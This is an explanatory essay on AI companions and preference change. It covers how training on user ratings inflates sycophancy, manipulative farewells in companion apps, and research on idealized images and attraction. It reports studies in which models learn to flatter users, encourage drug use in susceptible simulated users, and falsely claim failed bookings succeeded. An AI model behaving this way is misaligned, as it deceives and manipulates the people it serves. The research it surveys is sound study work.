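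Availability is the cue that companions exaggerate most, since no friend answers at every hour. It is hard to call this supernormal, though. A companion chosen only because everyone else is asleep is like junk food bought for its price rather than its taste. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of this research, also notes that people still prefer human empathy even though they sometimes have to wait for it. But the waits in experiments are probably shorter than those faced by people whose friends have stopped calling.

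The case that AI companions outdo people on signs of need is weaker than De Freitas suggests. Chatbots that make guilt appeals keep people talking longer than chatbots that don't, but that doesn't show that they hold people longer than a pleading person would. Zhou and colleagues found that people behaved less generously towards machines than towards humans (−0.65) and showed less moral concern, including less guilt (−0.38), so the same plea would probably move them more if it came from a person. Someone who has talked to a companion every night for a year may react differently, and De Freitas predicts that the appeals will work better on people who are more attached.

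For touch and shared risk, a text companion offers less than a person does, so there is nothing for it to exaggerate.

An experiment closer to the ones with gulls would have people describe a real problem to both a chatbot and a good friend. Each participant would receive both replies at the same time, read them, and choose which conversation to continue.

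## How training on user approval exaggerates warmth and agreement

In short written messages, AI systems validate people's feelings more reliably than most people do. A company can build such a system without intending to, by training a model on ratings from people who like affirmation even a little.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether users like a reply as one of several factors in the reply's rating, along with correctness and safety. But the rating doesn't record why a reply scored well, so if it did so partly by taking the user's side, training strengthens side-taking along with whatever else raised the score.

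### Choosing the best of 16 replies

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether he was right to leave his brother's wedding early after an argument. The model writes 16 replies, which differ in how useful they are (*U*) and in how strongly they affirm what he did (*A*). We can measure both from their averages, in standard deviations. Suppose also that the two are independent and that the rater cares about them equally:

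rating = *U* + *A*

The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The rating here is the sum of usefulness and affirmation, which are independent and each have a standard deviation of 1, so its standard deviation is √2, or about 1.41. The highest-rated of 16 replies therefore scores, on average, about 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.5 above the mean. Usefulness and affirmation contribute equally, so each is about 1.25 standard deviations above its own mean.

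The winning reply is more affirming than about 89% of the replies the model would normally write. If the rater had cared only about usefulness, the winning reply would have been 1.77 standard deviations more useful than usual and no more affirming.

Raters may well care less about affirmation than about usefulness. If the rating is *U* + *wA*, where *U* is usefulness, *A* is affirmation and *w* is the weight on affirmation, usefulness rises by 1.77 ÷ √(1 + *w*²) and affirmation by *w* times as much.

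| Weight of affirmation | Rise in usefulness | Rise in affirmation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.71 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

At a weight of 0.25, the rater gives up almost no usefulness and would have little reason to notice a problem, but affirmation still rises by 0.43 standard deviations.

Training also repeats the selection many times. If the model's typical reply came to resemble the winner, and its replies still varied as much as before, a second round with equal weights would add another 1.25 standard deviations. The average reply would then be more affirming than 99% of the original ones. The rise is slower in practice because the replies become more alike and developers usually penalize the model for moving too far from where it started. Still, repeated selection could make a model more affirming than the people whose writing it learned from.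 Thornton's comparison of AI sympathy to the average guess at a livestock fair fits a model that only imitates people, but training on ratings moves a model away from that average and towards whatever raters like.

Training on user approval makes a model more affirming only as long as raters want more affirmation. If people like affirmation up to a point and then find it cloying, as they do with sugar in a drink, they will rate gushing replies lower, and the model will settle near the level they like most. That level could still be well above what a friend would offer.

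### Whether people reward agreement

The arithmetic matters only if people give affirming replies higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, using three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

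Participants rated the affirming replies 9–15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, the gap was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. The margin of error implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points for individual ratings, so the gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation. If we drew one conversation of each kind at random, the affirming one would have the higher rating about 59% of the time. A reward model trained on many thousands of comparisons will learn even this slight preference.

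In the same conversations, talking to the affirming chatbot made people about 25% more convinced that they had been right in their quarrels and 10% less willing to apologize or make amends. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation. Participants also said they were more likely to return to the affirming chatbot, although stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual choices.

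Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from people disliking criticism rather than enjoying praise. This doesn't affect the selection argument, since a model can raise its ratings by avoiding criticism as well as by giving praise.

User ratings may not always favour warmth. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, half the replies had a friendly, human-like tone and half a neutral, machine-like one. The tone had no significant effect on how people rated the replies, how right they felt or how willing they were to make up. In advice about conflicts, then, people seem to reward a chatbot for agreeing with them rather than for sounding friendly.

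The models that companies release agree with users a great deal. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 of them, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude and Gemini. When people asked for advice, human respondents who took a clear position endorsed the user's conduct 39% of the time, and the models did so much more often. The models also sided with the user in 51% of 2,000 disputes in which readers of a Reddit forum had judged the user to be in the wrong. Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, which apparently means 49 percentage points, since the human rate for the Reddit disputes was zero.

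The Decoder, an AI news site, describes one of these disputes. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park that had no bins. The top reply on Reddit explained that the lack of bins was deliberate, because visitors are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's answer described the person's intention to clean up as "commendable" and the lack of bins as unfortunate.

### Warmth that brings agreement with it

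Companies also deliberately train models to be warm, which can make the models more agreeable even if no rater asks for it. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on medical, conspiracy-theory and general-knowledge questions with known answers.

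The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and to 11 points when the user stated a mistaken belief, such as that London is the capital of France. Both situations are likely to come up in conversations with an AI companion.

The extra training itself did not cause the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies, those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for a drop in the smallest one, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the problem.

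The experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that the qualities of a reply are correlated, though it doesn't show what raters reward, because they did not train on ratings. One explanation they offer is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns from human writing learns kindness and softening together. If agreement has a correlation of 0.4 with warmth, for example, then raising warmth by 1.25 standard deviations raises agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, even if raters don't care about agreement.

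Usefulness can suffer in the same way. The wedding example assumed that usefulness and affirmation were independent, but a man who behaved badly at a wedding needs to be told that he did. Suppose the two have a correlation of −0.5 and the raters, unable to judge which advice is good, respond to affirmation alone. Of 16 replies, the one they rate highest will typically be 1.77 standard deviations more affirming than average and 0.88 less useful.

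### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users. The model had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at the start. Other language models simulated the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of training, the researchers collected new conversations and ratings and trained the model again.

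Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. A chatbot therapist learned to encourage simulated users who said they wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded it for supporting them. A booking assistant learned to tell users that their tickets were booked when its software had failed, since the users couldn't see the error.

Most real people would not reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so Williams and colleagues reran the therapy experiment in a version in which only 2% of users would. The model learned to recognize those users from details in their background, such as signs that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. It encouraged them and gave everyone else sensible advice. A small minority can have this effect because a model that can tell the two groups apart gets the most approval by giving each what it rewards. Training on paid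 raters' judgments carries less of this risk, since the model usually knows nothing about the person who will rate it.

The usual safeguards worked only partly. Standard tests for sycophancy often detected no change, and they detected none when only 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Williams and colleagues also had another model screen out harmful conversations before training. The booking assistant then stopped lying about tickets, but it began to talk users out of their trips, asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

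These users were language models instructed to be easy to exploit, and Williams and colleagues call one of their settings unrealistic. The experiment shows what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would do so. There is some evidence that such users exist. According to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*, an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found rare cases in which the AI had undermined people's ability to make their own decisions, and those people at first rated the conversations positively.

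### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In terms of the wedding example, the update gave affirmation more weight.

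Before OpenAI released the model, it did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users. The users' approval was poor evidence about sycophancy, because the company had just trained the model on the same kind of approval.

The episode fits the selection argument well, but it doesn't isolate the cause, because OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. OpenAI called its account an early assessment. The episode also suggests that people will accept only so much flattery, since OpenAI could see within days, partly from user feedback, that something was wrong. A smaller increase in flattery might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

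OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people get tired of. But if months of flattery changed what satisfies them, training on long-term satisfaction would not help and could even reward the change.

### Apps that discourage people from leaving

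Some companion apps try to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye, and here the company may have chosen the behaviour, or at least the goal behind it. The audit in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found that all five major companion apps used emotional appeals on departing users. GPT-4o chatted briefly with each app and then said it was leaving, 200 times per app. On average, 37% of the replies were emotionally manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. A sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies.

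The same researchers then had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and say goodbye. People stayed another 16 seconds on average after an ordinary farewell. They stayed 98 seconds when the companion wrote "before you go, I want to say one more thing" and 42 seconds when it begged them not to leave. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of people who wrote back after a manipulative farewell, three-quarters repeated that they were going.

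Training on the number of messages would produce more of these farewells, whereas training on user ratings would probably weed out most of them, since people found them manipulative and said they made them more likely to quit the app. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) point out in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that the developers of XiaoIce, a companion with millions of users, explicitly optimized it for engagement. Choosing that target is deliberate, even if nobody writes the clingy lines by hand.

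An audit of what apps say can't establish why they say it. De Freitas and colleagues infer a design choice from the apps' commercial incentives and the contrast with Flourish, a reasonable but indirect inference. Knox and colleagues list training data as another possible cause, and a model could learn pleading farewells from romantic fiction. Users also write many of the characters. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, an interview study of 16 young adults, one companion threatened to kill himself when a woman tried to end the relationship. He was a user-made character modelled on a mentally ill man in a novel, so his threat is weak evidence of what the company wanted.

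The same interviews include a less dramatic case that looks more like sycophancy. A woman told her companion that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was "actually a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgment more often. A company could forbid its companions to threaten suicide, but this kind of agreement is harder to remove because it often comes in the same replies as real comfort and good advice.

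### Training against sycophancy

Developers can reply that they now measure sycophancy and train against it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for delaying a launch.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which people argued with it, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. People argued with it more often about relationships than about other subjects.

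These rates aren't comparable to those Cheng and colleagues found, though they look much better. Cheng and colleagues picked disputes in which the user was in the wrong, whereas many people who ask Claude for advice have done nothing it should criticize.

To reduce the problem, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations about relationships, with users pushing back in the ways that had made Claude give in. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's written principles. This training still selects among replies, but it no longer rewards them for pleasing the user. However, the grader may overlook the same kinds of flattery as the model it is grading.

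Anthropic then gave its newer models the opening of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Starting from such an opening makes it harder for a model to change course. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationships, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused this, since much else had changed between the two models.

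In one of these conversations, a user asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 said the messages weren't clingy, but pointed out that the user had been describing anxious thoughts all along.

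## What counts as a change of preference

Training a chatbot on approval can make it more affirming than most people. It is harder to find out whether this changes what users want from one another, because researchers observe behaviour, and very different changes in a person can produce the same behaviour.

Suppose Nora used to phone her friend Ben after a bad day at work. A year after installing a companion app, she opens the app instead. Her phone's records would show the switch, but at least six different changes could explain it.

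### Six explanations for one switch

Nora may have switched because she learned something. She used to think chatbots were useless for anything personal, and then one helped her word a difficult email to her manager. If she switched because of a false belief, correcting it should undo the switch. For example, she may think that nobody at the company that runs the chatbot can read her conversations, and go back to Ben when she finds out that they can.

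People can take a while to learn what they like, and *Preference Discovery*, by Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig, shows that their choices may look unstable in the meantime. It also shows that people can settle on the wrong ranking of their options, because they get feedback only on what they try. If Nora stopped phoning Ben after two bad calls, she would never find out that the next ten would have been better.

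The app may be easier to reach than Ben, who has a baby now and is asleep by nine. If she phones him again once his evenings are free, ease of access explains the switch. Taking the app away is a worse test, because she might phone Ben only for lack of anything else. Taking it away for a month and then letting her choose between the two would be more informative.

Nora may also have started to judge Ben by the app's standard of patience, which psychologists would call a contrast effect. He interrupts as often as before, but now it annoys her. If this is the only change, she should rate her other friends lower too but still rank them in the same order. Her ratings should recover after she spends some time in ordinary company.

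She may instead open the app out of habit, without thinking. Scott Criqui, the executive who had to remind himself that he could talk to other people, seems to describe this kind of habit. A craving is stronger, and she could feel one even if she no longer enjoyed the conversations. A researcher could ask her in the morning whom she would rather talk to that evening, and then see what she does. If she keeps naming Ben but opening the app, habit or craving is a likely explanation. A long break should weaken both, though a craving may get worse first.

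Phone calls may have become difficult because Nora is out of practice at listening and asking about the baby. If so, a break from the app won't restore the skill by itself, but practice with people should. Strangers who listened to recordings of her calls without knowing the dates would also find the recent ones more awkward.

Finally, Nora's values may have changed. She used to care about hearing Ben's troubles as well as telling him her own, and now she only wants a listener. She would then still choose the app even if she were well informed, Ben were free, she had taken a long break from the app and her calls with Ben went smoothly.

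These changes can cause one another. Easy access encourages a habit, the habit leads to fewer calls, and fewer calls mean less practice. A researcher testing for one has to hold the others constant or at least measure them.

### Explaining the switch with fixed tastes

Some economists would say that Nora's values need not have changed. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They explain changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, and they count time and effort as part of the price.

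In their model, people want things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. One example is the appreciation of music:

*M* = *f*(*t*, *S*)

Here *M* is the amount of appreciation, *t* is the time spent listening and *S* is the skill a person has built up from past listening. As *S* grows, an hour of listening produces more appreciation, so each unit of appreciation takes less time. People who hear a lot of good music therefore tend to want more of it, although they care about appreciation exactly as much as before. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated skill "consumption capital". Their examples of things that create a craving include "close contact with some persons", so they intend the idea to cover relationships too.

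Under the model, Nora might at first need 20 minutes with Ben to feel better, or 30 minutes with the app. A year later, she has learned to use the app and it has stored her history, so it takes 15 minutes. Ben takes 40, because she is out of practice and has to explain a year of office politics first. Her only goal throughout was to feel better, and she has switched to the faster source.

Some consumption uses up the capital instead of adding to it. Stigler and Becker's example is heroin, which makes later euphoria harder to produce. Suppose heavy use dulls the app's effect, so a unit of comfort takes Nora 30 minutes instead of 15. If she cuts back from four units of comfort a week to three, her weekly use still rises from 60 minutes to 90. On this account, her use grows because she is so unwilling to go without comfort, and her taste for it never changes.

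Stigler and Becker suggest that the two kinds of addiction could be distinguished by how much use falls when the price rises. Use should fall sharply if the addiction builds capital, and only slightly if it destroys capital. This test would be unreliable for AI companions, because a person with nobody else to talk to might keep paying even if the app had done no damage.

They treat habit as a way to save effort. A shopper who finds a good supplier will go back several times before comparing prices again. If a search costs *C*, a purchase costs *p* and the deal gets worse at a rate of δ with each purchase, the best number of purchases between searches is roughly

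*r* = √(2*C* / δ*p*)

If deciding whom to talk to takes half as much effort as the talk itself, and the last decision gets 1% worse with each conversation, Nora should reconsider about every tenth conversation. So she might keep opening the app for weeks after Ben's evenings became free, and in a short trial that delay could look like a preference.

The approach is weak because it can explain almost any behavior. Whatever Nora does, an economist can suppose that she has gained or lost some kind of capital that nobody has measured. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis can't be proved directly and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness.

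According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their paper led economists to largely stop discussing preference change. The encyclopedia also gives reasons to think that preferences do change. Hunger and hormones alter what people want, and most adults remember enjoying things as children that they no longer care for. It seems unlikely that all of them still want what they wanted at six and have only found an easier way to get it. The model is still useful because it shows how much of a change in behaviour researchers can explain without assuming that values have changed.

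### How institutions shape tastes

Bowles (1998), in *Endogenous Preferences*, takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that markets and other economic institutions shape people's values and tastes as well as supplying them with goods, partly by determining who meets whom, on what terms and to do what. Kranton (2017), in *The Devil is in the Details*, wrote that the economics profession had "(almost) caught up" with him.

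A companion app also sets the terms on which people interact. Its users never have to wait their turn or remember anyone's birthday. Bowles describes several ways terms like these could affect what people want elsewhere. One is mere exposure, since people often come to like what they encounter repeatedly. Another is learning by doing, in which people carry over to the rest of their lives whatever works in one part of it. He cites a 1965 experiment in which Breer and Locke gave people different sets of tasks. The tasks didn't mention subjects such as family or way of life, but they shifted people's attitudes on them in under four hours. Changes this fast may also reverse quickly.

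People also try to make their values match what they do. Bowles gives the example of a factory worker who becomes a foreman and soon adopts the opinions of other foremen. Nora might find it uncomfortable to believe that friends matter most while spending every evening with an app, and she could resolve the conflict by deciding that friends matter less.

Bowles defines preferences broadly as reasons for behaviour, including habits and addictions. By that definition, Nora's craving is already a preference. By a narrower one, it may not be, because she may choose the app while still ranking Ben higher. It is better to report cravings and rankings separately than to argue over which counts as a preference.

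His most useful contribution is the test that a changed preference should help to explain choices outside the setting that produced it. If Nora turns to the app only late at night, convenience may be the only reason. If she also starts to avoid friends who talk about themselves and looks for a flatmate who will expect nothing of her, the change is more general. Lylagrace M.'s impatience when other people talked about their own lives is evidence of this kind. A lost skill would also affect other settings, but someone who had lost only the skill would still want the conversations to go well.

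Bowles admits that few of the effects he describes have enough evidence behind them to convince a determined sceptic.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He calls preferences adaptive when people form them by adjusting what they want to what they can get. As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster thinks this happens without the person's awareness, as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

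Elster was concerned with theories that judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, since he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he was sure he couldn't have them.

A man whose friends have all moved away might say that he never cared much for company and that an AI companion suits him better. His preference may well have changed, but loneliness could have changed it before he installed the app. A study that began the day he installed it would find no further change, and readers of a later survey might attribute the earlier change to the app.

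Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, distinguishes several things that can look like sour grapes. The fox in the fable has formed a false belief about the grapes. Someone who gets over a former lover has stopped wanting that person. Some people still want something they have given up trying to get, and are unhappy. Others dwell on its defects, so their dislike hides a desire they still have.

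Breakey thinks Elster mainly had this last process in mind, because Elster's examples reverse quickly. Once the lover or the promotion becomes available, people admit they had wanted it all along. Researchers could therefore offer the lonely man company on easy terms. If he gladly accepts the first invitation, he probably never stopped wanting company. A refusal is harder to interpret, because he may have stopped wanting company or merely given up hope.

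### Preferences that people construct when asked

All these tests assume that Nora has a preference before anyone asks about it. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews evidence that people often form their preferences while answering.

In one experiment, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers in a Las Vegas casino two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both were worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when the researchers asked the gamblers for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one.

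Slovic's explanation is that people focus on the amount of money at stake when naming a price, but focus more on the chance of winning when choosing. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They listed 13 possible objections, but the reversals persisted in their experiments. Later experiments eliminated the reversals only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

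Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments rated AI replies higher but more often picked the human deck. Rating a reply may have drawn their attention to how well it was written, and choosing a deck to who was listening. If so, neither the rating nor the choice is the true preference.

Simon and colleagues (2008) found that the preferences people construct for one decision do not constrain their later ones. Choosing an app over a friend once is therefore weak evidence of a lasting change. Researchers who run before-and-after studies of preference drift have to ask the question in the same way each time, and on several occasions. Ideally, they would measure both ratings and choices, and report only a change in ratings if the choices stay the same.

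### Why the same choice can be a gain or a harm

| Change | Test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| New belief about the AI | Does correct information reverse it? | A gain if the belief is true, a risk if it is false |
| Lower cost of access | Does it reverse when people are as easy to reach? | Usually a gain, unless friendships lapse |
| Higher standard of comparison | Do ratings of people recover after a break from the AI? | Disappointment with friends, which may or may not be fair |
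| Habit or craving | Does she use the AI when she would rather not? | Often harmless if a habit, a harm if a craving |
| Lost social skill | Do conversations stay awkward until she practises? | A harm, even if she doesn't notice it |
| Change in values | Does it survive all these tests and appear in other settings? | Disputed |

Suppose three people each open a companion app five evenings a week. One had wrongly assumed that AI was no help with personal problems, and now gets good advice about caring for his father. Another wants to stop and can't. The third has become so awkward on the phone that her friends have stopped ringing. The company's records would show the same usage for all three, though only the first is clearly better off.

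Asking these people might not be enough to tell their cases apart. The person who can't stop would probably say so, but the one who has lost her skill might blame her friends for the bad calls and sincerely report that she has found better company.

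## Filters, idealized images and judgments of real people

If a chatbot's patience can make an old friend seem impatient, idealized images should already have made ordinary people seem less attractive. People have spent decades looking at film stars and models and, more recently, at filtered selfies. Since 1980, psychologists have tested whether seeing such images makes ordinary faces and partners less appealing.

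### Charlie's Angels and the centrefolds

Kenrick and Gutierres (1980) asked male students to rate a photograph of an ordinary-looking woman, supposedly a possible blind date for someone else in the building. Students who were watching *Charlie's Angels*, a television series about three glamorous detectives, when they were asked rated her as less attractive than comparable students who were not. Fans of the show might have been pickier to begin with, but two laboratory experiments gave similar results.

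A lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that a man likes the face less. In *A formal analysis of ratings of physical attractiveness* (Wedell, Parducci and Geiselman, 1987), people rated the same face higher when most of the other faces in the series were less attractive. A standard explanation is that a rating depends partly on where a face lies between the worst and the best in the series, and partly on how many of the others it beats. If the two count equally,

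rating = ½ × (position in the range) + ½ × (share of faces it beats)

Suppose the faces range from 1 to 9 in attractiveness and one woman's is a 5, exactly halfway. Among mostly plain faces, she ranks above 70% of the others and gets a rating of 0.60. Among film stars, she ranks above only 20% and gets 0.35. Only the rater's use of the scale has changed, so he could still put all the faces in the same order and ask out the same people.

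Cogan, Parker and Zellner (2013), in *Beauty beyond Compare*, found contrast in both directions, so a face can look worse after an attractive one and better after a plain one. When people see faces together, the effect can reverse. Geiselman and colleagues (1984), in *Context effects on the perceived physical attractiveness of faces*, put average faces between two others and found that attractive faces on either side raised the average faces' ratings.

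A lower opinion of one's partner would matter more than a lower rating for a stranger's photograph. Kenrick, Gutierres and Goldberg (1989) showed people in relationships either 16 nude centrefolds of the opposite sex or 16 pieces of abstract art. Men who saw the centrefolds rated their partners as less attractive and said they loved them less, but women showed no such effect.

Lehmiller (2016) points out in *3 Studies Refute Idea that Exposure to Sexy Centerfolds Harms Men's Relationships* that the experiment included only 30 men. With 15 men in each group, a difference has to reach about three-quarters of a standard deviation to be statistically significant. Any significant effect in an experiment this small will therefore look large, even if the true effect is tiny.

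Balzarini and colleagues (2017) repeated the original experiment in three preregistered studies, with Kenrick's advice. Each study had at least 120 men, and the combined results did not support the original finding. An experiment with two groups of 60 would detect a difference of 0.75 standard deviations about 98% of the time. Even pooled, three experiments of that size would miss a difference of 0.2 standard deviations about half the time. A large effect is therefore very unlikely, but a small one remains possible.

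Balzarini suggested in an interview for PsyPost's *Exposure to pornography doesn't reduce attraction and love for romantic partners* (Dolan, 2017) that nude images may have become so common that a few more no longer produce a contrast. If so, the replications are less reassuring than they look, because an experiment that shows a man 16 more pictures can't detect how the thousands he has already seen affected him.

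A newer experiment did find the effect. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the psychologist Alicia McLean randomly assigned 144 adults in relationships to watch 30 minutes of a pornographic pirate film, an animated pirate comedy or *Pirates of the Caribbean*. Heterosexual men rated their partners as less attractive and desirable after the pornography than after the other films. But about two-thirds of the participants were women, so there were at most about 16 heterosexual men per film, hardly more than in 1989. In an earlier abstract on the pirate films, *Do Straight Men Ruin Everything?* (Limke-McLean, 2023), the results also changed when the analysis included only heterosexual men. The finding needs replication because it depends on such a small subgroup.

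At most, these experiments show a brief shift in ratings, because all of them measured ratings soon after exposure and none recorded whom participants chose to date or stay with.

There is a little evidence about longer exposure. *Pornography, Preference for Porn-Like Sex, Masturbation, and Men's Sexual and Relationship Satisfaction* (Miller, McBain and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1988 experiment in which Zillmann and Bryant showed people pornography or innocuous films for an hour a week over six weeks. In the seventh week, those who had watched pornography reported less satisfaction with their partners' appearance, sexual curiosity and performance. That looks more like a lasting change in standards, although it is a single old result.

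In-Mind's *A primer on porn and relationships* describes a small experiment in which people who gave up pornography for three weeks reported more commitment to their partners than people who gave up their favourite food. Any harm to commitment may therefore fade within weeks. But participants could probably guess what the researchers expected, since few people think giving up a favourite food helps a relationship.

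### How exaggerated faces come to look normal

Looking at distorted faces for a few minutes can change which face a person prefers. In *Fitting the Mind to the World*, Rhodes and colleagues (2003) showed people faces with the same distortion. Afterwards, the faces that looked most normal and most attractive to them were closer to the distorted ones. The effect appeared even when the test faces were tilted 90° from the faces people had viewed, so an afterimage in the eye can't fully explain it.

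Psychologists call this perceptual adaptation. Unlike contrast, it changes a person's preferences, even if only briefly, because it changes the order in which they rank faces: a version that used to look odd now looks better than the original.

Alais, Stephens and Taubert (2025), in *Distortions of lip size bias perceived facial attractiveness*, measured how much looking at enlarged lips changes the lip size people find most attractive. They made faces with seven lip sizes, from thin to plump, and had people look for a while at lips two steps larger than the original. The lip size people preferred then rose by 0.42 of a step on the same face, about a fifth of the way to the enlarged lips, and by 0.15 of a step on other people's faces, about 7% of the way.

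Alais and colleagues worry that people with enlarged lips will get used to them and want them larger still. This could happen if people always prefer lips somewhat fuller than the ones they are used to. In the experiment, women preferred female faces with lips about half a step fuller than the originals. Adaptation alone would not make someone want ever larger lips, because once she has the lips she likes best, she is getting used to what she already prefers.

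Suppose people prefer lips half a step fuller than what looks normal, and everyone gets them. If "normal" then moves 7% of the way towards what people see, each round raises it by 0.07 × 0.5 = 0.035 steps. The preferred size rises by the same amount and stays half a step ahead, so the drift is slow but never stops. The fuller lips exploit an existing preference, and adaptation to them changes that preference.

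The drift requires each shift to last, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Face adaptation*, Kloeckner, Mueller and colleagues (2025) showed people celebrity photographs with altered contrast, then asked them to pick the unaltered photograph from a pair. The altered photographs still biased their choices five minutes later. In earlier research they review, the effect of altered colour saturation disappeared within five minutes, while the effect of distorted facial proportions could last at least a week. But these tests measure what people believe a celebrity looks like, which can change without affecting how attractive they find the face.

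People can also adapt to different groups of faces separately. In *A category contingent aftereffect for faces labelled with different religious affiliation* (2023), participants saw faces labelled "Christian" distorted in one direction and faces labelled "Muslim" distorted in the other. Their perception of each group shifted separately, and the effect was still detectable seven days later. If a label alone can lead people to form separate standards, they might also keep one standard for chatbots and another for friends.

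### Filters and edited images

Beauty filters make people look better to others. In *What is beautiful is still good* (Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), 2,748 people rated original and filtered photographs of 462 faces. The filter typically raised attractiveness ratings by one point on a seven-point scale, and no face's typical rating fell. Less attractive faces gained the most. The filtered faces also seemed more intelligent, trustworthy, sociable and happy.

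A filter fits the idea of a supernormal stimulus better than most modern things, since a developer can adjust it gradually and compare its effect on the same face. But Gulati and colleagues did not report whether filtered faces make unfiltered ones look worse. It might be possible to find out from their data. Each participant rated ten faces without knowing that half the pictures had been filtered, so one could check whether participants rated an original face lower just after seeing a filtered one.

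Most research on filters and idealized images concerns how people judge themselves. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* (2026) followed people over time and found that appearance anxiety and behaviour such as using filters each predicted the other. The two may reinforce each other, but something else, such as a critical group of friends, could increase both. Flinders University's *TikTok's muscle dream is a nightmare for young men* (2026) covers research on how fitness videos affect young men's satisfaction with their bodies and their intentions to use muscle-building substances. One of the researchers warns that such videos can lower satisfaction and encourage substance use.

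These are serious harms, but they don't show that anyone thinks less of other people. A young man who feels puny after watching bodybuilders might admire his friends as much as before. He might even avoid dating a woman because he thinks he isn't good enough for her, which to an observer would look much like finding her inadequate.

*New study links watching TikTok "thirst traps" to lower relationship trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of 65 couples about videos that show off attractive strangers. People reported less trust and satisfaction when their partner liked or followed attractive strangers who didn't look like them. Oddly, what people believed about their partner's viewing made no significant difference. The viewers may have behaved differently at home, or people in unhappy relationships may watch more of these videos. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't distinguish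 these explanations. It also doesn't show that the viewers judged their partners more harshly, because the viewers' partners were the ones who reported less trust and satisfaction.

### Pornography and satisfaction with a partner

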